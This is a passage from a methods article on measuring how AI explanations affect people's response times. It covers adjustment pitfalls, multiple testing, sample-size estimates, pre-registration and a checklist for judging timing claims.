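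Some statistical software still prints results in this situation, often by defaulting to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Applied to only the unadjusted differences and the average text lengths, that default gives +2.6, −5.4 and +5.1 points, close to the published +2.1, −4.8 and +4.6. The fall from 12.2 to 4.6 may come largely from an arbitrary division between format and length, so it is not good evidence that most of the benefit came from extra time or extra text.

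Researchers can safely adjust for things the explanation couldn't have changed, such as experience or reading speed measured on a neutral passage before the task. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar characteristics, the advantage of step-by-step explanations was 15.1 points. Randomly assigning how much time people have is a better way to find out how much of an explanation's benefit comes from extra time.

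### Planned tests and sample size

Marusich and colleagues, Spillner and colleagues, and Kayser and colleagues all treated their analyses of response time as exploratory. The p-value of an exploratory result is hard to interpret because the researchers could have run many other tests. If an explanation has no effect, the chance that at least one of five independent tests gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Trying several exclusion rules raises this chance further.

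A study can also be large enough to measure accuracy but too small to measure response times. Kayser and colleagues chose their sample size by simulating the effects they expected on accuracy. The table shows roughly how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% slowdown, based on the dropout study's estimates of how much response times vary between people and between trials.

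| Comparison | Trials per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 20 | about 90 per group |
| Separate groups | 100 | about 80 per group |
| Separate groups, wrong advice only | 5 | about 125 per group |
| Same people see both versions | 10 per version | about 25 in total |

Adding trials helps little when each person sees only one version, because the differences between people remain. With 40 people per group and 20 trials each, a slowdown must be about 31% to have an 80% chance of being detected. Showing everyone both versions requires far fewer participants, though the last row assumes that the explanation slows everyone by the same proportion. All these numbers are probably too low for a study that doesn't collect a first answer, because the dropout analysis used the time of the first answer to explain some of the differences between people.

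Pre-registration prevents much of the flexibility if the plan is specific enough. The hypothesis "Persuasive explanations will affect response time" doesn't specify the direction or size of the effect, the comparison, or how time is measured. A better hypothesis would be "When the AI is wrong, persuasive text will increase the geometric mean time from the end of the explanation to the first click by at least 20% compared with neutral text of the same length." The plan should also name the exclusion rule and the order of the steps. Loenneker and colleagues argue that researchers should report how they prepare response times as rigorously as they report the analysis itself.

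Stating the predicted direction of an effect is especially important for response times, because researchers who have seen the results can interpret either faster or slower responses as a sign of better checking. For example, a researcher who thinks persuasive text discourages checking should say in advance what pattern of response times and acceptance rates would count against that idea.

### A checklist for timing claims

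- Which events started and stopped the clock, and were they the same in every group?
- How much of the difference could come from reading or looking at the explanation?
- Is the result a difference in means, medians or geometric means, and does it depend on a few very slow responses?
- Which times did the researchers exclude, in what order, and how many from each group?
- Does the study report time and acceptance separately for right and wrong advice?
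- Did the analysis adjust for, or select people by, anything the explanation could have changed?
- Did the researchers plan the test in advance, and how small an effect could the study have detected?
- Is there any evidence besides time, such as clicks or eye movements, that people checked the advice?
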